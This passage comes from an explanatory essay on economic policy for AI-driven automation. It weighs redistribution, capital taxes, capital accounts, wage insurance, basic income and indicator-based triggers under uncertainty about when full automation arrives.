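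In *The Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) reach a similar view by considering an AI company that cares about society as well as profit. Using US data, they calculate that it should sell AI more cheaply than a company that cares only about profit, because the gains in efficiency outweigh the harm to equality. A company concerned mainly with keeping the labour market stable should charge more, but only in the short run.

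The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues in *How Much AI-Driven Productivity Growth Do We Want* that the benefits of productivity growth of 5% or 6% a year would clearly outweigh the costs, since rich countries already have policies to deal with the disruption. Those policies have coped with recessions and the decline of single industries, but they have never had to support most of the workforce for decades. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how they would cope with full automation.

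Growth would make generous payments easier to afford. Korinek cites an estimate that paying every American adult $10,000 a year would cost about $2.5 trillion, or about 9% of US output in 2024. In an economy ten times as large, the same payment would cost less than 1% of output, and a $100,000 payment would cost about 9%. The government would still need a way to collect the money, and Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that today's main taxes may stop working one after another as AI advances.

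The larger weakness of redistribution is political. It could make everyone better off, but only if a government adopts it. Fortune (2026) reports that Joseph Stiglitz fears AI will increase both political and economic inequality. If the owners of machines became powerful enough to block taxes, workers could lose their wages and receive nothing in return. But those owners could also block steering policies such as robot taxes and limits on automation, so this danger is not a reason to rely on steering alone. Workers can demand either policy more effectively while firms still need them, because they can strike as well as vote.

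## Which policy should come first when the date is unknown?

A government that expects full automation in ten years should prepare differently from one that expects it in a hundred. Since governments don't know the date, they have to weigh policies that help before full automation against those that help afterwards.

### How the date changes the value of a policy

Suppose full automation has the same chance h of arriving each year, and people discount future benefits at a rate r per year. A steering policy that brings workers $1 a year until full automation is then worth 1/(h + r) dollars today. A policy that pays off only when full automation arrives is worth its payoff multiplied by h/(h + r). The table uses r = 3%.

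| Yearly chance of full automation | Chance that it arrives by 2055 | Value of $1 a year until then | Value of $1 on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 16% | $27.80 | $0.17 |
| 2.4% | 50% | $18.50 | $0.44 |
| 3% | 58% | $16.70 | $0.50 |
| 10% | 94% | $7.70 | $0.77 |

The first two rows roughly match the lower and higher cases for the five claims, in which the chance of full automation by 2055 is 15% and 50%. Raising the yearly chance from 3% to 10% cuts the value of steering by more than half and increases the value of the later payoff by about 50%.

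Suppose a government can afford only one of two policies. The first raises wages by $10 billion a year until full automation, and the second is worth $200 billion on the day full automation arrives. If the chance of full automation is 3% each year, then at a 3% discount rate the first policy is worth $167 billion today and the second $100 billion. If the chance is 10%, they are worth $77 billion and $154 billion. They are equal at 5%, an average wait of twenty years, because a 5% chance of $200 billion is worth $10 billion. The discount rate doesn't affect which policy is worth more.

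The model is crude. In reality, the chance will change from year to year. Automation will probably spread gradually, so steering would lose much of its value before the end, as Korinek and Stiglitz's threshold implies. An extra dollar will also be worth far more to someone who has lost her wages than to someone the boom has made rich.

The most serious omission is the time it takes to build institutions. Suppose the government starts now on a system for sharing the income from machines, and the system takes ten years to set up. If the system is useless unless it is ready before full automation arrives, $1 on arrival is worth $0.27 today at a 3% yearly chance of arrival, and $0.21 at 10%. The policy is worth less when automation is expected sooner, because automation will then probably arrive before the system is ready. If the government can still finish the system afterwards, the values are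 $0.47 and $0.68. The policy's value therefore depends heavily on whether people could still obtain such a system once machines had replaced them.

### Why inequality could keep growing

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that he was wrong about the past but is probably right about an automated future. If bakery owners buy more ovens today, each oven earns less and bakers become scarcer relative to ovens, so part of the benefit goes to bakers. Once ovens no longer need bakers, owners can keep buying ovens without raising anyone's wages.

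Suppose one family has $100,000, earns 10% a year on it and reinvests half of the return. Another has $100 million, earns 12% and reinvests three-quarters. After thirty years, the first family's wealth has grown about fourfold and the second's about thirteenfold, so the second family is now about 3,000 times as rich as the first, up from 1,000 times.

Economists often measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same rate of return, the Gini for incomes would rise to 0.75. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The actual figure could be even higher than 0.75, because poorer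 households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would gain little from automation. Small investors also can't easily buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

Most people would not necessarily become poorer. The family with $100,000 still ends up four times as rich. But a family that starts with nothing and loses its wages has nothing to reinvest, whatever the rate of return. Poor countries would have a similar problem, since they have been catching up by importing machines that make their cheap labour more productive.

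Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to limit this inequality. They call permanent steering hopeless because, if wages keep rising, a machine that replaces people will eventually become profitable. A tax on land and other natural resources can't raise more than those resources earn, which is about 5% of income. A tax on consumption could make living standards more equal, but a few people would still own the machines and have the power that comes with owning them.

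The tax would have to be global because investors can choose where to put their money. If one of two equal countries raised its tax, investors could put all their new money into the other. They would need about a decade to build up twice as much capital there if capital earned 5% a year, but only one year if it earned 100%. Governments can now threaten small tax havens with sanctions, but a haven that attracted most of the world's machines might outgrow the countries threatening it. Introducing *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Patel wrote that he and Trammell saw no obvious solution.

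The tax would also slow growth. If it cut the saving rate from 40% to 35% in a fully automated economy where capital is worth three years' output and 5% of it wears out each year, growth would fall from 8.3% to 6.7%. After thirty years, output would be seven times its starting level instead of eleven. Trammell and Patel therefore favour taxing large inheritances in particular. About half of what people leave when they die is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances does less to discourage saving.

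### Would workers end up paying the tax?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both the forecast and the remedy. He argues that labour's share of income reaches zero only if machines replace people perfectly in everything or if capital keeps earning enough to attract new savings forever. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet because equipment becomes obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return on top of that, new machines must earn 33% a year, no matter how many already exist.

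This is a fair objection to a labour share of exactly zero, but it matters less for policy, because even a 10% share would leave most households needing another income. Part of the 30% also reflects progress, since old chips lose value when the same money buys better new ones. Trammell, writing for Forethought, points out that labour's share falls towards zero in every standard model if automation is advanced enough.

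Albrecht's objection to the tax is stronger. If savers insist on a certain after-tax return, taxing capital leads them to save less until machines are scarce enough to earn that return even after the tax. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and wages fall. A worldwide agreement doesn't solve this, because savers can spend their money instead of moving it abroad.

Suppose output is 100, workers earn 70 of it under the standard formula, savers require a 5% return after tax, and 5% of capital wears out each year. A 50% tax on the return after depreciation eventually lowers output to 84 and wages to 59, and raises about 8 in revenue. Even if workers receive all the revenue, they end up with 67 instead of 70. After full automation, when wages are close to nothing, the same 8 would be nearly all their income.

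A heavy capital tax is therefore a poor policy for a country that will need workers for another fifty years, but could be vital for one that won't. The calculation probably overstates the harm in the early years, since savings take decades to adjust and very rich people may keep saving anyway. Albrecht also notes that governments could still tax consumption or land. Trammell and Patel added in January 2026 that, in a simple model of an automated economy, a flat consumption tax wouldn't discourage saving if the revenue were paid out equally to everyone. Governments therefore have other ways to share income, and the best reason to prefer a capital tax is its effect on political power.

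### Can redistribution wait until people need it?

Barnett and colleagues expect the wealth from automation to be shared largely without a special effort to bring that about. Social spending in rich countries has risen from single-digit percentages of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% now. They compare the end of work to the end of child labour, which families and lawmakers gave up once machines had made them rich enough. They calculate that if US tax revenue rose tenfold with output, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult over $150,000 a year. They accept that people without capital could starve on wages alone, but consider this risk small in rich democracies, where the wealthy have failed to stop progressive taxes.

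Social spending grew, however, while governments and employers needed workers, so the trend doesn't show whether rich democracies would share their wealth without that need. Pensioners are a better precedent, since they keep large benefits without working. But Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner note in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) that voters regard American pensions as earned by working. Adults who had never had a job would lack that claim.

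In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expects institutions to work well for some time after full automation and then decay. People support unemployment insurance partly because they could lose their own jobs. Owners of machines would no longer share that risk, and after a generation they might wonder why they were paying for everyone else. People who had lost their jobs couldn't strike, and they couldn't threaten to stop buying things either, because their spending money would come from taxes on the owners. As an example of how this might go, he points to American cuts to foreign aid, which was a small expense and went to people with no power over the government paying for it.

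The comparison exaggerates the danger while democracy works, though, because citizens can vote in American elections and foreigners can't. Trammell and Patel add that ordinary people could keep some power through their ability to do damage, even if nobody needed their labour. That seems a poor basis for a welfare state, because a government that feared its citizens might watch them more closely instead of paying them. Leicht's argument also doesn't require democracy to collapse suddenly. If benefits shrank by 3% a year relative to output, they would fall to two-fifths of their former share in thirty years, with no single cut large enough to start a revolt.

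The usual objection to early commitments is that they rest on uncertain forecasts. If full automation took until 2120, a heavy capital tax introduced in 2028 would have cost workers money for most of a century. An early law also might not last, since a later parliament that no longer cared about workers could repeal it. Leicht doubts that AI is heading for full automation, but still wants to build the institutions early, because people who had lost their bargaining power couldn't secure them later.

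The risk of losing bargaining power is a good reason to act before the evidence is conclusive, but not to adopt every form of redistribution at once. It favours measures that cost little if automation is slow and that are hard to undo. Dynan and colleagues argue that public ownership of shares is harder to undo than a tax. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, while selling or giving away public property meets more legal and political resistance.

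### Which policies help whether automation is slow or fast?

| Policy | If full automation is decades away | If it arrives within about ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Short retraining courses | Help people change jobs | New skills soon lose their value |
| Wage insurance | Makes up part of a pay cut | Little use when there are few new jobs |
| Broad ownership of capital | Pays a modest extra income | Pays a large income if people's stakes are big enough |
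| Taxes on consumption, land and large inheritances | Raise money without taxing wages | Replace lost taxes on wages |
| Basic income | Expensive, with much going to people who don't need it | Reaches nearly everyone who has lost wages |

American retraining programmes have a mixed record. According to Dynan and colleagues, the best results come from courses that prepare people for jobs local employers are trying to fill. Suppose a course raises a worker's pay by $5,000 a year until full automation. That raise is worth $83,000 if the yearly chance of full automation is 3%, and $38,000 if it is 10%. A $50,000 course therefore pays off only at 3%, while a $10,000 course pays off at both rates. An uncertain date is therefore a reason to choose short courses, which people can also repeat when their new job changes.

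Wage insurance pays part of the difference in wages when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. Under an American programme for workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade, a person whose pay fell from $40,000 to $32,000 could receive half the difference, or $4,000 a year, for up to two years. Karger and colleagues cite a study in which the programme shortened unemployment by more than a quarter of a year, raised total earnings by over $18,000 and paid for itself. Studies from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The American programme stopped accepting people who lost their jobs after June 2022. Restarting it would be a cheap first step, preferably with all laid-off workers eligible, since nobody can reliably tell which jobs were lost to AI.

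If the public owns a share of capital, its income from that share grows whenever automation arrives, without a new law. Suppose a public fund owns 10% of a country's capital and keeps that share. While capital earns 40% of income, the fund receives 4% of output. If output rises tenfold and capital's share rises to 95%, the fund receives 95% of *today's* output every year, though it would have to spend part of that on replacing old machines and buying new ones. Building such a fund would take a long time, because 10% of America's $70 trillion of capital would cost $7 trillion. Politicians might also use the fund to favour particular companies. Individual accounts reduce that danger, but people may sell their shares too early.

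Anthropic (2026) proposes that the government extend capital accounts to all working-age adults before job losses become visible, because savings need time to grow. At a 7% annual return, $5,000 grows to about $19,000 in twenty years but only $7,000 in five. If full automation came within five years, the account would replace a few weeks or months of pay, unless automation also made shares far more valuable. Anthropic accepts that people would also need other support.

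Taxes would have to change too, because a government can't count on growth alone to pay for benefits. Dynan and colleagues compare two scenarios in which all the gains from AI go to the richest fifth of Americans. The second has twice the extra productivity growth of the first, but federal debt after thirty years falls by 49% of GDP in both. In the second, all the gains go to owners of capital, whose extra income is taxed at about 15% instead of 26%. Even that scenario has only 6% fewer workers than normal, so it is weak evidence about an economy without wages.

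Basic income is the policy that depends most on timing. Paying every American $15,000 a year would now cost over $5 trillion, almost as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, therefore favour targeting benefits at those who need them while wages still matter, and a basic income once most people need support. They also want benefits that don't depend on having a job. Wage insurance conflicts with this because it pays only people who find work, so a government that introduces it now should be ready to phase it out.

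### What do economists and the public prefer?

Karger and colleagues asked their survey respondents whether the US should adopt each of six policies. The table shows four of the policies and the economists' forecasts of how each would change the share of adults working or looking for work by 2030. The ranges cover forecasts with and without rapid AI progress.

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour | Effect on share in the labour force |
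|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $25,000 a year for retraining, for two years | 72% | 79% | Up 0.5–1 points |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of former pay for 18 months | 62% | 64% | None |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | 37% | 48% | Down 2 points |
| A federal job at $15 an hour for anyone who wants one | 14% | 57% | Up 1–2 points |

Economists like the job guarantee least, even though they expect it to bring the most people into the labour force. Its funding may be one reason. A 0.5% sales tax would raise roughly $100 billion a year, enough for about three million guaranteed jobs, not counting the cost of benefits.

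Respondents gave their preferences without assuming any particular AI scenario, and economists consider rapid progress unlikely. Their support for retraining therefore fits the modest economic changes they expect and is weak evidence of what they would want if machines quickly took over most work. Several doubted that labour policies could keep up if AI advanced faster than people could retrain.

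The public's preference for jobs doesn't seem to depend only on its forecasts of how much work AI will do. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 Americans about a future in which robots and AI do almost all paid work, where 39% preferred guaranteed public jobs and 31% a basic income. Caring for children and old people could supply many of these public jobs, since it needs little equipment and many families can't afford enough of it.

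### Can a law wait for the evidence?

A government can put off the choice by passing a law that takes effect when an indicator crosses a threshold. Anthropic's framework mainly uses the unemployment rate. At about 5%, it recommends capital accounts, wage insurance and training. At about 10%, it adds longer unemployment benefits and would support rules that slow the replacement of workers, as long as the rules apply to every firm. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, governments would need lasting income support and new taxes. Anthropic lists options for that case, including taxes on AI use, but doesn't endorse any. It would pay some of those taxes, so its vagueness about them deserves more scepticism than its support for retraining.

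The unemployment rate is a risky trigger for policy. It reached 10% in 2009 and nearly 15% in 2020, and AI caused neither rise. It could also stay low during rapid automation if pay fell fast enough to keep people in work, as in one version of Korinek and colleagues' extreme path to 2030. Anthropic recommends watching wages and labour's share of income as well.

Dynan and colleagues suggest a different trigger for each policy. Help for displaced workers could start when unemployment stays high, and public purchases of company stock could start when capital's share of income passes a set level. If labour's share started at 60% and purchases were set to begin when it fell below 50%, they would begin by 2030 only on the extreme path. A chip shortage could push labour's share down temporarily, so the law might require it to stay below 50% for two years before purchases begin.

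A false alarm does little harm if it only extends unemployment benefits, because people need those in any deep recession. It does more harm if it introduces a heavy capital tax. Temporary help can therefore start at a low threshold, while permanent taxes should require several signs at once. But waiting until labour's share falls to 20% would be too late if Leicht is right, because workers might no longer be able to stop a repeal.

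A trigger also needs a working payment system. During the pandemic, many American states took months to deliver extended unemployment benefits because their computer systems were old. New systems would help in the next ordinary recession, and any later basic income could be paid through them. That makes replacing the old ones a better first step than any of the larger payments. A small public fund could start buying shares at the same time.
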